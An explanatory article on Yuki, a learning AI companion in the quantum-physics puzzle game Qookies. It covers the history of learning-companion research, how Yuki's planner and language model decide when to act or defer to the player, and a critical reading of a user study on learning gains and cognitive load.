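# AI game characters that learn alongside the player and defer when they do not know enough

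## What does it mean for a player and a game character to learn together?

Some computer games give the player a software-controlled companion that starts out knowing as little about the puzzles as the player does. The companion learns what objects do by watching and trying them, and it leaves the problem to the player when it doesn't know enough. The clearest built example is Yuki, the companion in Qookies, a phone puzzle game set in a quantum physics laboratory. Physics educators at LMU Munich coordinate the project, and the studios Quantum Gaming and Studio Merkas lead the development. *What does it take to make a learning game for quantum physics?* (2026), a news item from the Munich Center for Quantum Science and Technology (MCQST), announced a release for summer 2026.

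In one level of Qookies, the player has to make the letters B, I and T light up on monitors by putting levers from the inventory into slots and setting each one correctly to on or off. A player who gets stuck can ask Yuki to do it. If Yuki has already seen what levers do, it can place and set them itself, and Schrodt, Wermann and colleagues show it finishing the level this way in *Game-based and AI-assisted Learning about Quantum Science*. If Yuki has not yet seen anyone put a lever into a slot, it can't form a plan. It instead gives the player a suggestion in words, which is looser than a plan and may be wrong, and the player has to make the next move. Once the player tries a lever, both have learned something from the same event, and Yuki may respond differently to the next request.

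Yuki is a non-player character, a figure in a game that software controls. In this case, the software is an AI that acts and talks with the player. In co-learning, a person and an AI both improve at a task, or at working together, through the same interaction. The AI defers when it leaves a decision or an action to the human instead of acting or answering itself. The deference threshold is the level of uncertainty, risk or expected error above which the AI defers. For example, a character that has seen a lever work once, in a different slot, would leave the new slot to the player if its threshold were low, but pull the lever itself if its threshold were high.

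A character sometimes hands a task to the player for reasons other than ignorance. In another scene from Qookies, Yuki needs a laser switched on, but it is behind a locked door, in the room where the player is, so Yuki asks the player to turn it on. Yuki's plan is complete, but Yuki can't reach the laser, so learning more would not change the request.

Three technologies matter for what follows. Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored higher. In its simplest form, this takes a great many attempts. Model-based planning needs fewer attempts because the program also keeps a record of what each action does to each object. It uses this record to predict the results of different sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence with the best predicted result. Yuki's action planner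 works this way and can learn about an object from a single observation. A language model is a program that learns to continue a text plausibly by training on a large body of writing before anyone starts the game. This is enough for it to follow questions and answer them. The Qookies prototype used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta.

So Yuki starts out ignorant of some things but not others. The planner starts with no knowledge of the task and learns by observing play, according to *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026). The language model starts with what it learned from its training text, plus a description of the current level that the developers put in its instructions. Yuki is therefore a beginner at the game's levers and lasers, but can give a sensible answer to a player's question about Einstein and quantum mechanics from the first minute.

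### Tutor, pupil, assistant, co-learner

The machine has had several roles in educational software, which are easiest to tell apart by who knows what at the start and whose learning is the goal.

| Role of the machine | What the machine knows at the start | What the human knows at the start | Who should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The answers | Little | The human |
| Pupil | Little | Enough to explain the subject | The machine on the surface; the human, through explaining |
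| Assistant | How to help with the job | What they want done | Nobody has to, though the machine may adjust to its user |
| Co-learner | Little | Little | Both |

A single system can change roles. In *Taking a Constructivist Approach to Human-AI Co-learning Design*, Abich and Sikorski (2023) planned a tool for US Air Force aircraft maintainers that would support trainees in technical school and later serve them as a job aid on the flight line. The tool starts out close to a tutor and ends up close to an assistant, and they call the whole design co-learning. Yuki changes roles within a single conversation, acting as a co-learner when the subject is the levers and more like a tutor when it turns to Einstein.

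### Where the idea came from

In 1988 most work on teaching software aimed at a computer tutor. Chan and Baskin (1988), in *Studying with the Prince*, proposed adding a second machine figure, a learning companion that works at about the student's level while a computer teacher sets problems and comments. The title refers to a Chinese proverb about a child who shared the prince's lessons. (The proverb seems to have come afterwards. A retrospective, *Learning companion systems, social learning systems, and the global social learning club* (1996), describes the companion as an accidental outcome of looking for a sensible use of machine learning in tutoring systems.)

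Their subject was integration at first-year university level, and one of their sample scenes contains a deferral much like Yuki's. The teacher gives the companion

$$\int \sqrt{2-\sin 3t}\,\cos 3t\,dt.$$

Chan and Baskin wrote the following scene as an illustration while their program, Integration-Kid, was still in development. The companion substitutes $u = 3t$, which turns the problem into $\tfrac{1}{3}\int \sqrt{2-\sin u}\,\cos u\,du$. This is correct but makes little progress, so the companion says it is stuck and asks the student for a suggestion. The student proposes $u = 2-\sin 3t$, whose derivative supplies the $\cos 3t$, and the integral becomes $-\tfrac{1}{3}\int \sqrt{u}\,du$. If both partners run out of ideas, the teacher may step in.

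The companion also had a rough limit on effort. A student may well give up after failing for ten minutes, or three times, so the companion should get only a few attempts at a problem too. This limit is a kind of deference threshold, though it depends on the number of attempts rather than on how sure the companion is.

Chan and Baskin saw two ways to build such a partner. A simulated companion has access to all of the teacher's knowledge but deliberately makes weak moves to stay level with the student. A companion based on machine learning starts without the skill and acquires it. They thought the second kind more instructive, since a student could watch how it learns and hear it explain its hypotheses. They built the first kind because the learning programs of the day were not good enough and because, they argued, the companion "need not actually learn" for them to study its effect on students.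 A student may not see the difference, but it matters to the designer. A simulated companion asks for help when its script calls for it to look stuck, whereas one that learns has to detect that it is stuck.

People Power went further and removed the expert. Pierre Dillenbourg and John Self presented its theory in *A computational approach to socially distributed cognition* (1992). The system knows no more than the learner and learns by interacting with them. A human learner and a computer learner argued about how changes to an electoral system would affect election results, one putting forward an argument and the other refuting it. The computer stored the exchange as a network of arguments and later replayed it as a discussion with itself. Dillenbourg and Self ran People Power with a human and a computer, and with two computers. Both set-ups produced learning effects only when the discussion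 was intensive, with many arguments.

Looking back a few years later, Dillenbourg wrote in *From Mutual Diagnosis to Collaboration Engines* that the techniques of the time could not support real collaboration, by which he meant flexible exchanges that let two partners build a shared understanding. He gave an example from Memolab, a sister project in which the machine partner was an expert. A learner designing a memory experiment wanted the subjects to do nothing for 40 seconds, but the machine understood that they should do something. The learner could see the mistake but had no way to correct it, whereas two people could have resolved it in a sentence.

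### A loose vocabulary

The term "co-learning" has since spread well beyond teaching, into robotics, prosthetics and factory work, and its meaning has broadened. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 on people and machines that adapt to each other. They found researchers using "co-" to mean sometimes "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual", and using "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Among 77 studies, they counted 26 on mutual adaptation, 19 on co-adaptation, 17 on co-learning, 13 on mutual learning and 9 on co-evolution. These counts total 84, so some studies presumably fall under more than one label.

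The label is also a poor guide to whether both sides change. Kumar and colleagues classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way, but two-way adaptation was their main condition for including a paper, so this majority means little. One of the exceptions was a paper on "mutual" adaptation in a prosthetic hand that learns to recognise its wearer's movements from muscle signals. They judged the adaptation one-sided, which makes the hand an assistant in the terms of the table above.

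The review traces the term "co-learning" to a 2015 paper on people and AI systems working together on a colour-design task. That may be true of the literature searched, but Dillenbourg and Self were already writing about a "computerized co-learner" in 1992. The review's history also omits the older work on learning companions.

The most careful definition in the review comes from Emma van Zoelen, a Dutch researcher on human-robot teams. She describes co-learning as alternating between two stages. In the first, called co-adaptation, the partners adapt their behaviour to the task and to each other. In the second, they keep up what works by communicating about it. Two partners who settle into a good routine without being able to talk about it have adapted, but they have not yet learned together in van Zoelen's sense. Abich and Sikorski build on the same work and define co-learning as "learning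 how to learn with another entity", a stricter definition that a player and a character who both get better at levers would not obviously meet.

### What each partner can learn

Distinguishing between the things a partner can learn clears up much of this confusion. A partner can learn the task, such as what a lever does or which substitution works. It can learn about the other partner, including what they know, what they tend to try, and how far to trust them. It can also learn how to work together, such as who does what and when to ask. Abich and Sikorski make a similar division. They say a machine partner needs at least a model of the task and a model of the human, and they add "group awareness", the members' knowledge of how the group functions and how expertise is spread across it.

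Partners can get better at a task without learning how to work together. In the hardest exercises that Chan and Baskin planned, one partner chooses the method and the other carries it out, and then they swap. Both may get better at integration, but neither has to learn how to divide the work because the rules already do that. The Memolab expert could design a memory experiment, but it failed because it misinterpreted what its partner meant.

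Yuki and the player learn less symmetrically than the word "co-learner" suggests. As Schrodt and colleagues describe it, Yuki's learning is mostly about the task. The planner learns about objects, and the language model keeps a record of conversations and game events across sessions, so Yuki can refer back to what the player has said. None of the components they list estimates what the player understands or learns from experience when this particular player would like to take over. The player, however, can learn how levers work, what Yuki has and has not seen, and when asking is worth the trouble.

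### Why build a character that does not know the answer?

Schrodt and colleagues give several reasons for deliberately leaving a game character ignorant, even though the developers have the solution to every level. An AI that seems to know everything may discourage players from thinking for themselves. A character that learns in parallel with the player takes over some of the remembering of what the two have already found out, which leaves the player freer to concentrate on new material. Players can also see Yuki's progress, so they can compare its attempts with their own and adjust.

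Chan and Baskin put more weight on mistakes. It is useful to know that the substitution $u = 3t$ is fruitless, and a student who sees only good choices might never learn this. A partner who may be wrong also makes the student defend a choice or examine a rival one, whereas a teacher's answer would have ended the discussion. They also noticed that some students would rather ask a companion than trouble the teacher. Dillenbourg warns about unequal pairs, citing work by the psychologist Barbara Rogoff in which learners did not adopt a partner's strategy when that partner dominated the decisions.

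Yuki's ignorance has an engineering reason as well as educational ones. A planner that learns from scratch during play will sometimes fail to find a plan. Schrodt and colleagues call these failures "entirely intentional", because player and AI are both working from incomplete experience, and in some places they build the failures into the game. The educational argument may well be right, but it also excuses a limitation that this kind of planner would have anyway. Testing whether Yuki's ignorance has educational value would require some players to work with the ignorant Yuki and others with a Yuki that knows every solution but is otherwise identical. The study by Schrodt and colleagues instead compared a Yuki that only introduced the story and the goals, one that could also chat, and one that could chat and act.

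## How does the character in Qookies learn, and what does it do when it does not know?

Yuki's action planner and its language model learn in different ways. Schrodt and colleagues call the two, together with the software that links them, an Embodied Language Model. It is "embodied" in that the planner can handle objects in the game, which gives the language model something definite to talk about.

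This division matters most when Yuki does not know enough. The language model will almost always produce dialogue, even when the planner finds no action to take. This mismatch causes much of what is confusing about Yuki's behaviour.

### What each part does

Both programs depend on a perception module, which tracks the objects in the level, any changes to them, events in the game and the story, and the player's actions. This information seems to come straight from the game software, so Yuki presumably doesn't have to identify objects, such as levers, from images.

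Before each reply, the language model reads a text prompt containing the level description, a list of the objects present, Yuki's role in the story, and the record of conversations and events. The developers also tell it which physics concepts the level is about, but not how to solve the level. The only learning that Schrodt and colleagues describe for the language model is that new conversations and events are added to the record. The model itself stays as Meta trained it. *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* describes both programs as adapting through reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with this and may just be loose wording.

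The planner breaks down what it observes into models of individual objects. Each model predicts what will happen when someone does something to an object in a particular state. For example, a lever model might predict that switching on a lever in a slot lights the letter connected to that slot. The planner stores a model after a single observation, which is called one-shot learning.

Keeping the models separate lets the planner recombine them. Suppose a level has ten levers, each either on or off, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. If the levers work alike and don't affect one another, a program with a model of one lever can predict all 1,024, while a program that stored only whole scenes couldn't predict a setting it had never seen.

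The planner still needs a way to recognise that a new lever is the same kind of thing as the old one. Schrodt and colleagues assign this task to "mini-generalizers", which developers can either define in advance or build as small neural networks, but they don't say which kind Qookies uses. If the developers wrote a rule that all levers are alike, they supplied part of what looks like Yuki's insight.

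With these models, the planner can simulate even sequences of actions that nobody has tried. It simulates only part of the game world at a time, which keeps the search manageable. If $\pi$ is a sequence of actions and $\hat R(\pi)$ is the total reward that the planner predicts for it, the planner chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \hat R(\pi).$$

The last major part is the embodiment interface, which translates between the two programs. It turns a plan, such as taking a lever, putting it in a slot and switching it on, into a structured description that the language model can put into ordinary sentences. It can also turn a player's instruction to Yuki, such as to light up the letter I, into a goal for the planner. If the player tells Yuki a fact about the game, the interface is meant to pass it on as if Yuki had observed it. So in the full design, Yuki can learn by watching the player, by acting,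 and by being told.

### What the Super Mario agents add

The published description of Yuki's planner doesn't explain what a stored model looks like or how the search proceeds. However, Schrodt and colleagues present the design as continuing an earlier project at the University of Tübingen, in which Fabian Schrodt, students and other researchers built learning characters for a clone of Super Mario Bros. Those characters are probably a good guide to how Yuki's planner works, although it may well differ in places.

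In *Cognitive Game Characters*, Schrodt (2016) explains that Mario's knowledge consists of rules. Each rule has a precondition (such as Mario being in the "large" state), an interaction (usually a collision from a particular direction) and the probabilities of the events that may follow. Mario constantly predicts what its actions will do. When something happens that it didn't predict, it adds a rule or updates an existing one.

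In *An Event-Schematic, Cooperative, Cognitive Architecture Plays Super Mario* (Schrodt, Röhm and Butz, 2016), Mario starts with no rules. An instructor tells it to jump while it is standing under a block. The block breaks, and Mario learns the rule that a large Mario can break this type of block by hitting it from below.

Characters can also learn from each other's experience. The magazine Kill Screen describes a scene in which a user asks Toad, a second character, what it knows about iron blocks. Toad knows nothing about them, and then Mario breaks one in front of it. Toad can learn the rule by watching, but the rule includes who broke the block, so Toad need not conclude that it can break blocks too. The same issue arises when Yuki's planner observes the player using a lever, because this shows only that the *player* can use levers. Characters can also learn by talking. According to the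 University of Tübingen's *Super Mario gets social intelligence*, Mario can ask Toad how to collect coins and then try it.

The Mario agents could learn from a single event partly because their designers simplified the problem. They assumed that effects follow immediately and occur where the collision takes place, so the agent doesn't have to search for causes elsewhere. In Qookies, a lever can light up a letter on a monitor some distance away, so Yuki's planner must connect the two in some other way, which the published description doesn't explain.

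Mario could also admit when it didn't know something. IBTimes UK's *Mario Lives! Nintendo icon endowed with artificial intelligence by German students* describes a video in which a student asks Mario about Goombas, a common enemy in the game. Mario replies that it doesn't know anything about them. The student tells it to kill one, and afterwards Mario reports, "If I jump on Goomba, then it maybe dies."

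Mario's answers are trustworthy because they come from a fixed grammar that turns his rules into words. Without a rule about Goombas, he has nothing to report. His hedging also comes from the rules. In an example from Schrodt, a rule that gives a 0.7 probability of a coin becomes a sentence saying that Mario will "probably" get one. Yuki speaks much better than Mario, but its language model can produce a fluent sentence about a laser whether or not the planner has a model of lasers.

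To make a plan, Mario uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. Here the steps in the path are interactions, and likely interactions are cheap. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, then the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$P = \prod_i p_i.$$

The usual way to turn this into a shortest-path problem is to give each step a length of $-\log p_i$. The lengths add up along the path, so the shortest path is the one most likely to work.

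For example, in one scene an instructor orders Mario to destroy a block on a ledge too high for Mario to reach. Toad can jump higher, so Mario plans to climb onto Toad, ride up to the ledge, get off and break the block. Mario's rules give probabilities of 0.6 for climbing on, 0.6 for getting off and 1.0 for breaking the block. If the steps are independent and the ride is safe, the plan has a 0.36 chance of success.

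Mario proposes the plan anyway. Toad works out its own plan from what it knows. If that plan is more promising, Toad makes a counterproposal, which Mario always accepts. Otherwise, Toad accepts Mario's proposal. The agents use the probabilities to rank plans. Schrodt and colleagues don't describe a minimum probability below which the Mario agents would give up, so a 36% plan is good enough if nothing better is available.

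### One lever, then another, then a laser

A made-up puzzle with objects from Qookies shows how the parts would work together in Yuki. The player has to light up the letters B, I and T. Two of the letters need levers, and the third needs a laser.

1. The player puts a lever into the first slot and switches it on, and the B lights up. The planner had no model of levers, so it stores one.
2. The player opens the "Do something" menu and lets Yuki act. There is a second lever and an empty slot. Yuki has never seen anyone use this lever, but the generalizer treats it as the same kind of object. The planner simulates putting it in the slot and switching it on, predicts that another letter will light up, and finds that this beats leaving the lever off. Yuki carries out the plan and the I lights up.
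3. The player asks Yuki to act again. The T depends on the laser, which nobody has switched on yet. The planner can simulate moving the levers around, but none of this lights up the T. It can't predict what the laser will do, because it has no model of the laser. No sequence of actions leads to a simulated reward, so the planner has no plan.
4. The player switches the laser on and the T lights up. The planner stores a model of the laser, and Yuki could use this laser, or perhaps a similar one, next time.

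Nobody has published a numerical deference threshold for Yuki. The failure in step 3 does the job of one. If we count only the reward still to be gained, the rule amounts to this: Yuki acts if

$$\max_{\pi} \hat R(\pi) > 0,$$

and otherwise leaves the next move to the player. This is a reading of the verbal description by Schrodt and colleagues, who write that the language model takes over when the planner is "unable to simulate rewards".

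The rule is simple and needs no tuning, but it only detects ignorance that leaves the planner without a plan. In step 2, Yuki had seen only one lever work, yet it acted on the second without hesitation. If the second lever had worked the other way round, the planner would still have found a plan, but a wrong one. If Yuki learns as the Mario agents do, it would notice the failed prediction and learn from it, but only after acting.

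Qookies contains a natural trap of this kind. The level after the B-I-T puzzle is about qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and it introduces levers that can be on, off or both at the same time. A planner that carries over its old lever model will be confident about something it has never seen. Whether Yuki actually falls into the trap depends on how the generalizer sorts levers, and on whether the developers saw this coming. (They may even want it to happen, since a player could easily make the same mistake.)

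Instead of deferring, Yuki could also respond to an unknown laser by switching it on to see what happens. One of Mario's basic motivations is curiosity, which makes it seek out objects it hasn't dealt with before, and Schrodt and colleagues also list exploration among the ways Yuki is supposed to learn. Exploring would teach Yuki about the laser faster than waiting for the player, but it would also take the discovery away from the player, which rather defeats the purpose of the game. Schrodt and colleagues don't discuss how the design trades off exploring against deferring.

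### Three ways the next move ends up with the player

When a player asks for help and still has to make the next move, this could be for any of the following reasons.

| What the player asked for | What the planner finds | What the player gets | What would let Yuki do it next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | No plan | The problem back | Seeing the missing object in use |
| An action | A plan with a step that Yuki can't reach | A request to carry out that step | Getting access to the object |
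| A hint | No plan | A suggestion that the language model improvises | Seeing the missing object in use |

In the scene with the laser behind a locked door, Yuki lacks only a way to reach the laser. Its request in the middle row is therefore different from deference, though the two are easy to confuse. In step 3 above, Yuki would have no plan even if it were standing next to the laser, so unlocking the door would not help.

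The Mario agents show how a planner can arrive at such a request. Before choosing a plan, an agent runs a simulation to find the places and objects it can reach, which Schrodt and colleagues call its scope of action. In one scene, Toad wants a coin. He knows how to collect coins, but this one is behind a block that only Mario can break. The planner simulates Mario breaking the block and recalculates what Toad can reach, which now includes the coin. The plan therefore starts with an action by Mario.

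This worked because the researchers gave each agent full knowledge of the other's physical abilities, such as how high it can jump. Yuki can have similar knowledge of the player's position, since the game tracks which room the player is in. It is harder to know what the player understands. "Please turn on the laser" is enough for someone who has used the laser, but a player who hasn't may need to be told how. Toad could also reply with a better plan, while Schrodt and colleagues describe no way for the player to negotiate with Yuki's planner other than giving it new instructions.

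When the player asks for a hint, the planner first searches for a plan. If it finds one, the interface passes it to the language model, which puts it into words. If it doesn't, the language model improvises a hint from the conversation so far and the description of the level. The improvised hint may still be useful. Language models are trained on a lot of text about lasers, and "maybe try the laser" would be an excellent suggestion in step 3. But no part of the system has checked that the suggestion works in this level, or even that it's possible.

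One player in the user study wrote to the character, "I don't have the laser in my inventory". The player seems to have been replying to a hint they couldn't follow, although *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* doesn't quote the previous message. The paper does suggest that incorrect or impossible answers may have confused or frustrated some players.

The problem is worse because the language model words both kinds of hint in the same voice, so a player can't easily tell whether a hint rests on a successful simulation or on a guess. The software has this information because it has just chosen between the two routes. Schrodt and colleagues mention "explicit uncertainty markers" as part of Yuki's design, but they don't show what these look like or connect them to the planner's failures. A simple remedy would be to state in the language model's prompt that the planner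 found nothing, and to have Yuki introduce the suggestion as a guess. Mario's "maybe" marked uncertainty in roughly this way, with much simpler technology.

### Does Yuki defer or improvise?

The two main papers on Qookies give different impressions of what Yuki does when it doesn't know enough. The body of the 2025 paper describes the improvised reply. *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game*, from February 2026, describes Yuki as deferring to the player and doesn't mention a switch to improvised hints. The abstract of the 2025 paper also describes Yuki as deferring "when uncertain", so a design change between the two papers seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

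A more likely explanation is that they are describing different menus. In the version tested in the 2026 paper, players could choose "Talk to" for a conversation or "Do something" for an action. An action needs a plan, because a sentence from the language model can't move a lever. Without a plan, Yuki has nothing to carry out, so the move goes back to the player by default. A conversation needs only text, which the language model can always supply, so on this reading Yuki defers on actions but not in conversation.

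If that's right, "defers when uncertain" somewhat overstates what the design does. Yuki can't fake having a plan when a player asks it to act, so the player can tell when it doesn't have one, but a player who asks for advice gets advice either way. Neither paper describes what appears on the screen when the player chooses "Do something" and Yuki has no plan, though this detail matters a lot. If Yuki said, "I've never seen anyone use that laser. Can you show me?", the player would know what Yuki was missing and how to fix it. If Yuki just stood there, the player might reasonably conclude that it was broken.

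The 2026 paper notes that the planner can't help in new situations, and that players who ran into this on their first try may have decided the AI was no help at all. The developers had told players at the start of the game that Yuki would need to learn from them, but that is easy to forget by the time it becomes relevant.

### What exists so far

Schrodt and colleagues call the architecture a "full, theoretical design" and say they have implemented and tested major components of it in Qookies, but not all of it. They don't specify which components are finished. In their examples from the game, Yuki places levers, chats, gives hints and asks the player to switch on the laser. They list more proactive help as future work, so in October 2025 Yuki's ability to help without being asked was incomplete at best. The user study used an even earlier version of the game, called "Prof. Unknown" in their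 slides.

The same slides label the planner as proprietary. In *Playing your way into the quantum world* (2025), an interview with the trade fair Quantum Effects, Nikola Merkas of Studio Merkas says the technology behind Yuki is the "brAIn engine" from Quantum Gaming. Outside researchers can download and test Llama 3.1 70B, but not the part of Yuki that decides whether it knows enough to act. The two papers also don't report how often the planner failed to find a plan, or found one that didn't work. Those two numbers would show whether "no plan" is a good sign that Yuki doesn't know enough to act, and the developers could presumably get them from the game's logs.

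The public has been able to try Qookies at events. Munich Quantum Valley's *GALaQSci*, a report from one of the project's partners, describes visitors playing it with Yuki on four tablets at a games fair in Augsburg in November 2025, when it was still in development. It's less clear whether people can play it at home yet. The release planned for summer 2026 doesn't seem to have been publicly announced as of early December. The project page, MCQST's *GALaQSci*, describes a planned free smartphone game and an augmented-reality version, but it has no download link and ends with "Stay tuned!"

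## Did people learn more by playing alongside it?

Players learned about as much without Yuki's help as with it. This is the main finding of the user study on Qookies by Caroline Wermann, a doctoral researcher in physics education at LMU Munich, and colleagues. They first presented it in spring 2025, in an abstract in *KI II* (2025), part of a German Physical Society conference programme, and published it in full in February 2026. Players who had Yuki act for them did find the subject less complex than players who only chatted, though it's uncertain why.

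### How the study worked

Wermann and colleagues randomly assigned players to one of three versions of the game. The first had no AI help, and Yuki only introduced the story and the goals. The second had chat, and the third had chat plus actions. Complete data came from 152 people: 95 school pupils, 39 university students and 18 others.

Each session lasted about 50 minutes. Players took a test, played for about 25 minutes, took the test again and filled in a questionnaire on cognitive load. The test had 16 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a player who guessed every answer would score about 4. Topics included how a qubit differs from a bit and what happens to a qubit when someone measures it. Several questions involved the Bloch sphere, a globe-shaped diagram of a qubit's state. *Learning about Quantum Technologies using Games*, a set of slides by Küchemann, one of the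 study's authors, explains that the game combines short "learning nuggets" with levels in which players apply them, so players didn't have to work everything out from the puzzles.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Psychologists commonly distinguish three kinds:

- Intrinsic load comes from the subject itself. It grows with the number of ideas that a learner has to keep in mind at once and with how much these depend on each other. Players rated two statements about it, one of which was "The topic(s) covered in the game were very complex."
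- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. Players rated three statements, for example on whether the instructions were unclear.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into building up knowledge and making it automatic. Players rated four statements on whether the game had improved their understanding.

Wermann and colleagues expected Yuki's demonstrations to reduce extraneous load in particular. A player who watches Yuki place a lever can see which object matters and how to use it, without first turning a written hint into actions.

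### Everyone improved by about the same amount

| | No AI help | Chat | Chat plus actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 75 | 35 | 42 |
| Median score before playing (out of 16) | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Median score after playing | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Average gain, in standard deviations (d) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

All three gains were statistically significant, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. If Yuki's help had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear in more than half of such studies (p = .583).

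This doesn't show that the help was useless. Wermann and colleagues had calculated that they needed 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much room this leaves. Dividing each gain by its t-value gives a standard error of about 0.085 for the group without AI help and 0.107 for chat plus actions. The 95% confidence interval for the extra gain from chat plus actions is then about

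$$(0.43-0.42) \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.085^2+0.107^2} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.27$$

standard deviations. The whole gain was only about 0.4, so the data are compatible with Yuki's help increasing it by more than half, and also with Yuki's help cutting it by more than half.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the game. No group spent the 25 minutes doing something else, and people often do better on a test the second time they take it. In their slides, Schrodt and colleagues attribute the gain to the game and a "reflection period", so they seem to allow that the game wasn't the only cause.

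The test may also have been a poor measure of Yuki's influence. It covered physics concepts, which the game teaches in all three versions, while players mostly used Yuki to get through levels. People can do better on a task without understanding the concepts better. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a large university study in which AI improved students' performance on programming tasks, but their conceptual understanding did not differ significantly from that of students using traditional resources. Yuki may have helped players finish more levels, or finish them faster, without raising their test scores. Wermann and colleagues don't report how far each group got in the game.

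### Was it easier with Yuki's actions?

Extraneous load, which the demonstrations were supposed to reduce, was nearly identical in the three groups (p = .96). Germane load didn't differ significantly either (p = .42). Intrinsic load was lower with chat plus actions than with chat alone (d = 0.60, p = .026), but not significantly lower than with no AI help (p = .081).

The contrast between those last two results is weaker than it may appear. Both p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of comparisons, in this case three. Without it, the p-value for the comparison with no AI help would have been about .027. Based on the published t-values and group sizes, the group with actions reported roughly 0.43 standard deviations less intrinsic load than the group without AI help. The chat group reported about 0.18 more than the group without AI help, which is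 well within the range of chance. So most of the 0.60 gap between the chat group and the group with actions comes from low ratings in the group with actions. Schrodt and colleagues wonder in their slides whether the language model increases intrinsic load, and it might, but these data give little reason to think so.

Wermann and colleagues suggest that chatting is hard work because players have to reflect on their problem and turn it into a question, which they don't have to do when Yuki acts. That's plausible, but according to the usage figures, 36 of the 42 people who used Yuki's actions also chatted, even though they had an alternative.

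The ratings are also weak evidence for Schrodt and colleagues' claim that learning became "measurably easier". Both statements on intrinsic load are about how complex the game's topics and concepts seemed. Watching Yuki place a lever doesn't make superposition less complex, though it may make a player feel better about the experience. Prior knowledge also affects the ratings, since a familiar subject seems simpler, and the group with actions had the highest median score before playing. The differences in those initial scores weren't significant, and they can't fully explain the ratings, because the group with no AI help started lowest but didn't report the highest load. However, the analysis of cognitive load doesn't adjust for them.

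### Thirty people changed groups

The table groups people by how they used Yuki, not by their random assignment. Wermann and colleagues originally assigned 47 people to play without AI help, 50 to play with chat, and 55 to play with chat plus actions. Seventeen people in the chat group never chatted, and eleven in the group with actions used neither function, so these 28 were counted in the group without AI help. Two more had access to Yuki's actions but only chatted, so they were counted in the chat group.

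Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the version of the game. Regrouping players by whether they used the chat is understandable, because someone who never opens it can't learn from it, but it undoes part of this similarity. A confident player who finds the puzzles easy may never ask for help. Moving that player to the group without AI help also moves their low complexity ratings and good test score, and leaves the chat group with the people who felt they needed to ask.

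The people who moved out of the group with actions seem to have differed from those who stayed. Of the 13 who left, 12 were school pupils, about a third of the pupils in the group. The other was a university student, the only one to leave among the 21 members who were not pupils. This left the group with a larger share of university students and other adults, who may well have found the physics less daunting to begin with.

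The standard remedy is to analyse all players in the groups they were randomly assigned to, regardless of what they did afterwards. This estimates the effect of *offering* Yuki's help, which is what a teacher choosing a version of the game would want to know. Wermann and colleagues could add this analysis without collecting new data.

The grouping might change the results. In October 2025, Schrodt and colleagues listed the original group sizes in their slides and found intrinsic load lower with chat plus actions than with chat alone, but not significantly lower than without AI help. In January 2026, Küchemann seems to have used a different grouping, with 65, 32 and 55 people, and reported significantly lower load than in both other groups. The February paper, with groups of 75, 35 and 42, again reported a significant difference only from the chat group. All three found lower load than with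 chat alone, which is somewhat reassuring. Whether Yuki's actions made the game feel easier than having no AI seems to depend on who counts as having had no AI, or perhaps on how strictly the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

If Küchemann's group of 55 is the original one, it includes the 13 people who never used Yuki's actions. Including them should dilute any benefit of the actions, but the result looks stronger with them. The statistical correction could explain this, or something other than Yuki's demonstrations could have lowered the ratings.

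### What players asked Yuki

Wermann and colleagues also read the 246 messages that 71 players had typed, about three and a half each. Two raters sorted the messages independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what to do next | 124 | 50% |
| Asking about an underlying concept | 20 | 8% |
| Discussing something said earlier | 12 | 5% |
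| Offering a hypothesis or idea | 0 | 0% |
| Other, such as "How are you?" | 90 | 37% |

The categories follow a scheme from educational psychology called ICAP, which ranks learning activities from passive through active and constructive to interactive. Messages in the top two levels would have been hypotheses and discussion. There were no hypotheses, and the bar for discussion was low, since the message about not having the laser in the inventory counted. (What this means for the comparison with two pupils working together is a question for later.)

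But the log only covers what people typed. A player who suspects that the second lever works like the first doesn't need to tell Yuki, because trying it takes a second. So players may have formed plenty of hypotheses and tested them in the game without typing them, but nothing in the log suggests that they wanted Yuki's opinion on them.

Wermann and colleagues think that players treated Yuki as a tutor and expected it to know the solution. The early version's title, "Prof. Unknown", probably encouraged this, especially if it was also the character's name. One player opened a message with "Hi Prof. Unknown" before asking for an explanation of qubits from the basics.

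Of the 105 people who could use Yuki, 28 didn't. Wermann and colleagues offer several reasons. Players could finish the levels without it, and some may not have realised it was still available after its introduction. Some said they wanted to solve the levels themselves and that using the AI would feel like cheating. An unsuccessful first request may have put others off.

### Did Yuki's ignorance keep players thinking?

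Wermann and colleagues argue that Yuki's actions lowered intrinsic load without encouraging players to let Yuki think for them, because Yuki was learning too and couldn't supply immediate solutions. They contrast this with earlier research on ordinary chatbots, in which learners accepted answers uncritically and did less thinking of their own.

If people do learn more by playing alongside characters like Yuki, that is the best argument for building them. But the study can't show this because it didn't compare Yuki with an all-knowing version. The chatbot research can't provide that comparison either, since it involved different people doing different tasks.

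The study also didn't measure over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output or help when one's own judgement or effort would have been better. To measure it, the researchers would need to know what players did after getting help, such as whether they followed a bad suggestion without checking it. The results cover what players typed, but not how often they chose "Do something" or what they did next. Equal test scores are only indirect evidence, though they make it less likely that Yuki seriously harmed learning in these 25 minutes.

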